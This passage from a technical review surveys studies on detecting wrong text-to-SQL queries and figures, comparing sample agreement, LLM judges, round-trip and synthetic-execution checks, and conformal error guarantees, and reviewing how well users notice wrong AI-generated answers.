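A detector can catch most errors by rejecting most queries. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, found that this becomes a serious problem when the databases differ from those in a model's training data. For the models they trained themselves, they scored each query by its least certain token, reasoning that one wrong part can make the whole query wrong. They then used a statistical model fitted to graded queries to separate probable errors from the rest.

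The paper doesn't make clear how many correct queries this discards. It defines its false discovery rate as the share of rejected queries that were right, but then subtracts that rate from accuracy, which makes sense only if the rate is a share of all queries. The last column below shows what each reading implies:

| System | Databases | Errors caught, % | Correct queries discarded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
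| T5-large | Unfamiliar | 79.5 | 13 or 34 |
| DAIL-SQL, with a GPT model | Unfamiliar | 98.2 | 41 or 75 |
| T5-large | Hospital records | 70.5 | 1 or 5 |
| DAIL-SQL, with a GPT model | Hospital records | 79.3 | 8 or 19 |

On either reading, the detector performed much worse on unfamiliar databases. The comparison slightly favours the hospital records because that test includes unanswerable questions, which were easier to detect than wrong queries for answerable ones. The detector's confidence in wrong queries had no visible relation to their length or to the number of tables and columns they used.

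### Agreement between samples against a separate judge

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared many signals on the same queries. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and the study scored the most common of the eight, which matched the reference result 45.1% of the time.

Three of the signals measure how many of the eight queries agree, by comparing their text, structure or results. A judge is a separate call to a language model that is given the question, the schema, BIRD's hint and the query. It estimates the probability that the query is right but does not run it.

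| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Agreement of results | 0.613 |
| Agreement of structure | 0.619 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.669 |
| Agreement of text | 0.675 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude judges combined | 0.822 |

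Whether a query ran and returned rows did not help predict whether it was right. Richardson concludes that signals which don't examine the query's logic score no higher than about 0.68. That conclusion may be too strong for token probabilities. Richardson averaged the log probabilities, which ranks queries in the same order as the geometric mean, and Ramachandran and Sarawagi found the geometric mean much weaker than the product. In their tests on BIRD with the Llama models, the geometric mean scored 0.69 to 0.70, close to Richardson's 0.669, while the product scored about 0.75.

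Agreement between samples failed as a confidence signal because the samples often shared the same mistake. The number of joins in the reference query hardly affected accuracy, but questions that needed a ratio or percentage were right only 27.7% of the time. A model can choose the correct tables and still divide by the wrong total in all eight sampled queries. Agreement was a weaker signal on simpler queries (AUROC 0.638) than on those with arithmetic, nesting, conditional logic or grouping (0.690). On simple queries, the model was often wrong without any variation between samples. The samples varied when a question needed a nested query, and the AUROC for agreement then reached 0.804.

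A judge can notice such a mistake because it compares the calculation with the question. For the query that joins the shop's orders to their items, it can check whether an order with two items should count twice. As a judge, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.813 on questions with arithmetic, but it did worse than agreement on questions with grouping. Its scores correlated only moderately with Claude's (0.43), so the two judges missed different errors. Their raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.319 and 0.210, but a combined score fitted to graded queries had an ECE of 0.031.

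The judge has to be strong enough for the queries it checks. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judged them, the judge's AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.641 for agreement.

Richardson also tested whether a model can review its own work by having GPT-4o-mini revise each query if necessary and state its confidence. Accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, but average confidence was 97%, and the model gave at least 90% for 99% of the queries. The ECE was 0.501 and the AUROC 0.637. The same model was better at ranking the original queries when asked to judge them in a separate call, so the way of asking probably mattered.

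Four small classifiers trained on 6,400 graded queries to judge whether SQL is correct reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases from their training data, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on databases they had not seen. GPT-4o, with no such training, scored 0.710 on the same test. A small trained classifier may still be the better choice for a company that can grade queries on its own database, because it needs no further call to a large model.

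### A composite score and a preregistered test

Some commercial systems combine several checks into one confidence score. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited such a score from Numberz.ai, the company they founded. It combines checks on five points:

- whether the query's tables exist and its joins connect matching values
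- whether the numbers in the written answer appear in the results
- whether the answer covers the whole question
- whether the answer makes claims that the data do not support
- how far five samples agree

The system shows an answer if the score is at least 0.80, shows it with a warning if the score is between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds it if the score is below 0.60. Serious faults bring the score below 0.60 regardless of the other checks' results.

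GPT-5.1 answered BIRD's 1,534 development questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers, allowing for differences in form and errors in the reference queries. The designed confidence score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.624. Using this score, the system withheld 35.7% of the right answers and 43.7% of the wrong ones.

Agreement alone reached 0.721, so the other checks had made the score worse. The main fault was that the score took the lower of two values, agreement and a checklist value, and the checklist value dropped to zero if an answer contained any unsupported claim, even in commentary outside the main point. The company's prompt encouraged such commentary. For example, one answer called a superpower frequent in the data based on a single count. Answers that lost points for unsupported claims were right 71.9% of the time, almost the same as the overall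 72.9%.

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule. The new score is the share of the five samples whose result matches the answer shown, and failed checks can only lower it. They fixed the rule, its thresholds and four predictions before generating any answers for Spider. Afterwards they also repeated the BIRD test:

| Score | BIRD, first run | Spider | BIRD, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed score, AUROC | 0.624 | 0.566 | 0.589 |
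| Agreement with checks, AUROC | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| Agreement alone, AUROC | 0.721 | 0.749 | 0.739 |

The main prediction held on Spider, where the new rule's AUROC was 0.159 higher than the designed score's (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.221). The new rule withheld 8.8% of right answers, compared with 49.0% for the designed score. Part of this drop came from withholding less overall, since the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%. If the designed score had also withheld 35.6% of wrong answers, it would still have withheld about 31% of right ones.

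The researchers also correctly predicted that the new rule would withhold fewer right answers without making the answers shown much less accurate. Their other two predictions failed. They expected answers with an empty result to be right at least 30 percentage points less often than average, but the difference on Spider was 19.6 points. They also expected the extra checks to improve on agreement alone, but on Spider the checks moved 157 right answers and 9 wrong ones from "show" to a lower category without withholding any additional wrong answers.

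The preregistered test on Spider was less demanding than it sounds. The designed score's fault had already appeared on BIRD, so it was likely to appear on Spider too. The researchers lost the original test program and rebuilt it and its prompts after they had set the plan. Only 73 Spider answers were wrong, below their minimum of 100. A model graded the answers, and rebuilding that grader raised the measured accuracy of the first BIRD answers from 72.9% to 82.6%. Still, the improvement over the designed score appeared with both graders and with plain execution accuracy.

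When the researchers planted invented tables, bad joins, wrong numbers or placeholder values in correct answers, the score caught all 240 errors. It did much worse on the model's own mistakes because most of them used real tables and sound joins but calculated the wrong thing.

The study's results are less favorable to judges than Richardson's. When GPT-5.1 judged its own answers, its AUROC was 0.805 on Spider, higher than agreement's, but 0.715 and 0.689 on the two BIRD runs, where it was level with agreement or below it. Averaging the judge and agreement scores did better than agreement alone on all three, reaching 0.837 on Spider. When execution accuracy was the standard, though, the judge ranked below agreement on all three and averaging helped much less. Richardson's strongest judges were different, more capable models than the one that wrote the queries, which may partly explain the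 contrast.

A second model's answer may be a more useful signal than the first model's confidence rating of its own answer. On Spider, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result differed from GPT-5.1's for 28% of the answers. GPT-5.1 was right on 81.0% of those, compared with 92.6% overall. Using Claude's result to break ties in the agreement score raised the score's AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800.

### Translating queries back and running them on invented data

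Alrashed and colleagues, whose audit found that many apparent failures came from wrong labels, developed two more structured ways to check a query.

Round-trip critique translates the SQL back into a question. A model first receives only the query and the schema, and writes the question that the query seems to answer. If the model also had the user's question, it might describe what the query was meant to do instead of what it does. A second call scores how well the new question matches the user's from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the query if the score is below 4. The shop's faulty join might become "What is the sum of order totals, counted once for each item?", which clearly differs from "What are total sales?"

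Synthetic execution works like a unit test. A model invents a tiny database that fits the schema and works out the right answer to the user's question from it. The database engine then runs the query on this data, and the system rejects the query if its result differs from the model's answer. For the shop, the model might invent one order of 30 with two items and expect total sales of 30. The faulty join would return 60, so the system would reject the query. The same query would pass if every invented order had only one item, so the method depends on the model inventing data that exposes the error.

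The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both methods and for a simple critique, in which a model judges the query directly. They tested all three on queries for Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA:

| Check | Wrong queries rejected, % | Correct queries rejected, % |
|---|---|---|
| Simple critique | 22.5 | 6.2 |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5 | 16.9 |
| Round trip and synthetic execution | 59.8 | 30.5 |
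| All three | 63.6 | 32.6 |

In the last two rows, a query is rejected if it fails any of the checks. The paper's headline figure, 64% of errors flagged, therefore requires all three checks, although its conclusion attributes the figure to the two new methods alone. Using all three also rejects almost a third of the correct queries. Running the two new methods together takes four calls to the model and more than 90 seconds per query.

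Errors in the answer keys make the checks appear to reject more correct queries than they do. After checking 90 rejected reference queries by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that synthetic execution rejects only about 4.2% of truly correct queries (99% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.6%) and catches about 59% of wrong ones, up from 40.5% before the correction. They made no corrected estimates for the three checks combined.

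Wrong queries still often passed when they left out a requested column or loosened a condition. Some correct queries also failed because the invented data were unsuitable. In one case, a made-up table recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted an average. Other correct queries failed because the model's expected answer included columns nobody had asked for.

### Answering only some questions

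A system that uses a detector to decide which results to show is answering selectively. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. If $a$ is the accuracy without a detector, $h$ the share of wrong queries it catches and $f$ the share of correct queries it rejects by mistake, then

$$\text{coverage} = a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-h), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{a(1-f)}{\text{coverage}}.$$

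Suppose a system writes 1,000 queries and 800 are correct. The table applies the rates of Alrashed and colleagues:

| Detector | Correct, shown | Wrong, shown | Coverage, % | Selective accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Synthetic execution, measured rates | 665 | 119 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| All three checks, measured rates | 539 | 73 | 61.2 | 88.1 |
| Synthetic execution, re-estimated rates | 766 | 82 | 84.8 | 90.3 |

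With all three checks, users receive 127 fewer wrong answers but also 261 fewer correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the re-estimated rates for synthetic execution, users receive 118 fewer wrong answers and only 34 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a correct one does good.

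As models improve, most rejections become false alarms. If 950 of the 1,000 queries were correct, the three checks would reject 32 wrong queries and 310 correct ones. The same detector is therefore less useful when a better model writes the SQL, especially if that model's remaining errors are subtler.

Richardson applied selective answering to BIRD, where 55% of the queries were wrong. Thresholds came from half of the questions and the results below from the other half:

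| Target error rate | Share answered with all signals | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

No threshold on agreement alone met any of these targets, because even the queries on which the samples agreed most were wrong too often.

A system that works in several steps can also stop before it has a final query. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) presents a method for deciding at two points in an agent's run whether to continue or abstain, based on token probabilities, executed queries and checks on individual clauses.

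### Guarantees on the error rate

A confidence threshold that meets a target error rate on one set of questions may miss it on the next. Conformal methods use graded questions to choose a threshold that bounds the error rate on new questions, provided the new questions come from the same source. With some of these methods, the bound holds with a stated probability, such as 90%.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that any such guarantee requires a minimum amount of abstention. Let $\mu$ be the error rate without abstention, $\alpha$ the target and $p$ the share of questions answered. Wrong answers that the system shows make up at most $\alpha p$ of all questions, and wrong answers that it withholds make up at most $1-p$. Hence

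$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If 20% of the queries are wrong and the target is 5% among those the system keeps, it must decline at least 15.8% of the questions. A perfect detector would reach this minimum by rejecting 158 wrong queries out of 1,000, leaving 42 wrong among 842. Real detectors also reject correct queries, so the system must decline more. For Richardson's target of 30%, the minimum is about 36%, but the system declined 73%.

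The accuracy of the model that writes the SQL therefore limits what any confidence score can guarantee. Richardson also calculated a formal guarantee at 90% confidence, but only the loosest target, an error rate of 40%, could be guaranteed. The guarantee covered 16% of the questions, and the observed error rate on those was 22%.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) argues that the execution labels used for grading determine the risk that a conformal method reports. A guarantee of at most 5% errors therefore means only that at most 5% of answers will differ from the answer key, which can itself be wrong. The guarantee also breaks when the method is moved to an unfamiliar database, because the questions no longer come from the same source as those used for calibration.

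### Why agreement seems to work better on tables

Voss found that agreement between answers had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.86 on tables, whereas Richardson found 0.61 to 0.68 in SQL. Different kinds of error probably explain part of this difference. A model that adds up a column in text can skip one row in the first run and a different row in the second, so its wrong answers tend to vary. A database engine doesn't skip rows, so the errors that remain in text-to-SQL are mostly the model's misunderstandings of the question or the data, which it tends to repeat.

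Consistent with this explanation, Xu and colleagues found that a model asked five times for SQL usually chose the same interpretation of an ambiguous question. Wang's tests on financial questions showed that repeated mistakes also occur on tables, so the difference between SQL and tables is one of degree.

Grading seems to matter as well. Voss allowed numerical answers to differ by up to 1%, while Richardson required the query to return the same result as the reference. Venkat and Anjali graded the same SQL answers in two ways, which changed the AUROC of agreement considerably:

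| Test | Graded by a model | Graded by execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| BIRD, repeat | 0.739 | 0.690 |
| Spider | 0.749 | 0.651 |

Their figures are close to Richardson's under execution accuracy and approach Voss's results on WikiTableQuestions under the more flexible grading. Strict grading makes agreement look like a worse signal of correctness than it is whenever all five samples give a correct answer that the key rejects. The flexible grading may have been too lenient towards answers on which the samples agreed, because the grading model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the answers.

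The studies also used different models and questions, and none measured agreement on the same questions both with the table in the prompt and with it in a database. To separate the causes, researchers could give one model the same small tables both ways and grade all the answers against the same verified key.

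## Wrong figures in the hands of users

Confidence scores for text-to-SQL apply to a query or its result, but many users read only a sentence that a model has written about the result. That sentence can be wrong even when the query is right. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, followed answers from a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime reports through to the final sentence. They consider separately whether the query runs, whether its result is right, whether the written summary matches the result, and whether components added to prevent errors cause new ones.

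### From the query to the sentence

The researchers built two agents on the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. The simple agent writes a query, runs it and summarises the result. The full agent also filters out questions unrelated to the database and has the database engine check each query before running it. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

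Both agents answered 96 questions five times with each of four prompts. The table shows the average number of questions per run for the shortest prompt, a single sentence, and the longest, which has ten rules and four worked examples:

| Agent and prompt | Right result | Wrong result | Query failed to run | Question rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, short prompt | 59.6 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 0 |
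| Full agent, short prompt | 81.6 | 6.4 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Simple agent, long prompt | 87.8 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Full agent, long prompt | 84.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

With the short prompt, a third of the simple agent's queries failed, mostly because this database requires double quotes around column names in capitals. The longer prompts explained this, and nearly all queries then ran. The full agent also solved the problem by retrying. Over all its runs, 160 of its queries failed the first check, but a later attempt passed every time, so all of its queries ran.

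However, both agents still returned a wrong result for about four to six questions per run, whichever prompt they used. Retries can't fix these queries because they run without errors. One query returned 23 districts with no homicides, while the reference query returned four. As the visible failures disappeared, silent ones rose from 13% of the simple agent's failures with the short prompt to 76% with the long one.

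With the short prompt, the full agent repaired 146 queries over five runs, and at least 114 of those repairs (78%) led to a right result. Rao and colleagues don't report the exact number, but the agent returned 32 wrong results in total, so at most 32 repairs led to a wrong one. "Right" here includes results that differed from the reference but that another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged equivalent. Nobody checked those judgments, which account for 12 percentage points of the overall accuracy of 85.5%.

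The third outcome, the summary, was wrong surprisingly often. In one case the query correctly returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the model wrote 2,158,806. Of 849 answers based on a single whole number of at least 1,000, only 399 (47%) repeated that number exactly. The model was also given only the first ten rows of each result, although some correct results had as many as 77.

The copying errors stopped abruptly. In the first 27 of the 40 runs, the model copied the number exactly in 110 of 560 answers (20%), and in the last 13 runs it did so in all 289. The researchers had not changed their code. They suggest that the company hosting the model may have changed how it ran, but they could not confirm this. The overall figure of 47% is therefore not typical, but the errors show that a summary can be wrong even when the SQL is right. Having the database do the arithmetic is less useful if a model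 then has to copy the answer. A simple program could catch this error by checking that every number in the summary also appears in the query result.

The filter caused the new errors. It accepted a question only if it contained both an action phrase, such as "how many" or "list", and a data word, such as "crime". It rejected the same eight valid questions in every run. One was "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", which it rejected because neither "which" nor "highest" was on its list of phrases. With the long prompt, the simple agent lost only two questions per run to queries that failed to execute, so retries could recover little, while the filter blocked eight. The user can at least see a rejection and rephrase the question. The researchers did not test retries without the filter, so the filter's exact effect is unknown.

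### Do people notice?

Venkat and Anjali argue that a reader may miss a wrong answer because the system writes it in the same assured prose as a right one. Readers who know SQL can inspect the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) tested how such users perform in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. The researchers randomly assigned 20 analysts and graduate students to write SQL by hand or to use a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, which displayed its SQL and let them edit it. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints that named the relevant columns.

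The tool cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. With only ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out, and without that session the tool group's accuracy was 50%.

Thirty-four of the tool group's 65 wrong answers were silent failures, meaning that the query ran and returned a plausible result. People who wrote their own SQL also produced silent failures, which accounted for 26 of their 43 wrong answers. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted Douglas Adams and other people with that surname.

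Users' satisfaction was no more reliable than many models' stated confidence. Eleven participants, four of them from the tool group, left usable think-aloud recordings. When tool users said something positive during a task, such as "looks good", their final answer was wrong in 10 of 23 cases. Confusion was more informative, as tool users got 31% of tasks right when they had voiced it and 67% when they had not. The other group showed a similar pattern (57% and 88%). These comparisons rest on very few people.

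Ipeirotis and Zheng did not plant errors, so their study can't show what share of wrong queries a careful user would catch. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, came closer by giving 16 people complex queries that they knew were wrong. Participants had 20 minutes to repair each one, usually with help from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5:

| Help available | Attempts | Finished | Finished and correct |
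|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Language model and search engine | 43 | 32 | 23 |

The model seems to have helped, although the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. But nine of the 32 repairs that participants finished with its help were still wrong, and participants rated their trust in its responses at a median of 6 out of 7.

GPT-5.4 repaired the same queries correctly 90 to 100% of the time when the researchers prompted it directly. Participants often gave the model less information. Of their 60 prompts about a query, 33 came without the task description or the schema, and some participants deliberately withheld information so that the model would not take over the task. The wrong repairs may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor checking. Ordinary users also have a harder task than the participants, because nobody tells them that the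 query is wrong.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

People who can't read SQL or code depend on an explanation of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals a model's analyses of a TV company's sales, described in plain language. The tasks involved statistics and forecasting rather than SQL. The researchers corrected any descriptions that didn't match the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three best performers.

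The ten participants found many valid flaws, but they caught no flaw consistently, and each of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.

In a second survey, 18 people saw the analyses as numbered steps, either alone or with two alternatives for each step. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed the flaw in the original text and eight of nine in the numbered steps, but only four of nine when the steps also listed alternatives. The extra detail may have distracted people from an obvious flaw. On four of the eight tasks, however, people found the most flaws when they saw the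 alternatives.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affect belief in individual claims. In one experiment, 90 people whose work involves data analysis rated ten statements, four of them wrong, about visitors to an online shop. One of the wrong statements gave the figure for all ages as the figure for visitors aged 45 to 70. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw Python code with its output, and a third saw the steps of the calculation in a panel, with any error marked in red.

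They rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), and later rated the chatbot's reliability on a similar scale:

| Explanation | Right claims | Wrong claims | Reliability of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Steps, errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.77 |

Without an explanation, people believed the chatbot's wrong claims at least as much as its right ones. People who were shown code were better at telling the two apart, even though more than half of them had little or no coding experience. But their average rating for wrong claims was close to zero, so as a group they were undecided about whether those claims were wrong. They still rated the chatbot as fairly reliable after seeing it get four claims in ten wrong.

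The red marks had already pointed out the errors, so the low rating of −2.17 doesn't show that people find errors by reading the steps. A real checking system would miss some errors and leave them unmarked. In an experiment with 90 other people, where every claim was right, showing the steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. The steps might also make an unmarked error more convincing, but neither experiment tested this. The experiments measured belief rather than decisions. Law and Li's employer developed the technique.

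Alrashed and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations written by language models lead people to rely on flawed output. The newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the explanation reveals. An explanation that points to a specific conflict with the data can lower trust in a wrong figure, but people often miss the flaw when they read a fluent description of the method.

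Studies from before 2025 used much weaker models and are now mainly of historical interest. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested tools for finding and repairing SQL errors with 26 people. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, using the tools was not significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL directly.

### A maker's warning

Some software makers warn users about wrong figures. Microsoft did so in its documentation for COPILOT, an Excel function that let users prompt a language model from a spreadsheet cell and returned the text or numbers the model generated. Microsoft advised against using it for financial reporting, and recommended ordinary formulas such as `SUM` and `XLOOKUP` instead for numerical calculations and lookups in the workbook. It also warned that the same formula could return a different result when Excel recalculated it.

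This advice fits the evidence on table question answering, where models make many more mistakes when they have to calculate in text. But it no longer describes a current product. The function was only a preview, and Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) set 14 September 2026 as its end date. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* notes that the company gave no technical reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence that Microsoft dropped the function because it was inaccurate.

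Office Watch also points out that every call to the function came with the same notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect. The notice reminds users to check but doesn't identify which figures need checking. Because it is the same for right and wrong figures, it would have an AUROC of 0.5 as a confidence signal.

### Documented and plausible harm

Wrong figures in spreadsheets were affecting important decisions long before language models existed. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported incidents from 1995 to 2026, collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling caused 71 of them.

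In 1995, an accountant at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign and turned a loss of $1.3 billion into a gain, so the company had to take back a dividend it had promised. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million caused by one wrong date. Governments supporting austerity cited a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, whose spreadsheet left five countries out of an average. A query that silently drops rows would cause the same kind of error. Critics also disputed other parts of Reinhart and Rogoff's method.

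People, not AI, made these three mistakes, which show what a wrong figure can do once an organisation relies on it. The experiments with language models document an earlier stage, in which people submit wrong results and believe wrong claims. Some of these figures could plausibly go on to affect real decisions, as Alrashed and colleagues warn, but neither their argument nor the experiments document such a case.

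The number of public incidents is a poor guide to how often this happens. Thorne and Collins point out that their archive leaves out errors that drew no attention, mistakes that someone caught in time, and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. Large errors are also easier to notice. Sutter County in California caught one in 2026, after a shifted row in a spreadsheet raised its share of state school funding from $25 million to about $105 million. A discrepancy of a few percent might have passed unnoticed.

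A wrong figure from a language model can be hard to trace once someone copies it into a report, because the question, the query and the original result may no longer be attached to it. For the case to become public, someone has to notice the error, trace it to the model rather than to the data, and disclose it. Even if each step happened half the time, independently of the others, the public would hear of only one case in eight. Keeping the query and its result with every reported figure would make it easier to trace errors to the model.
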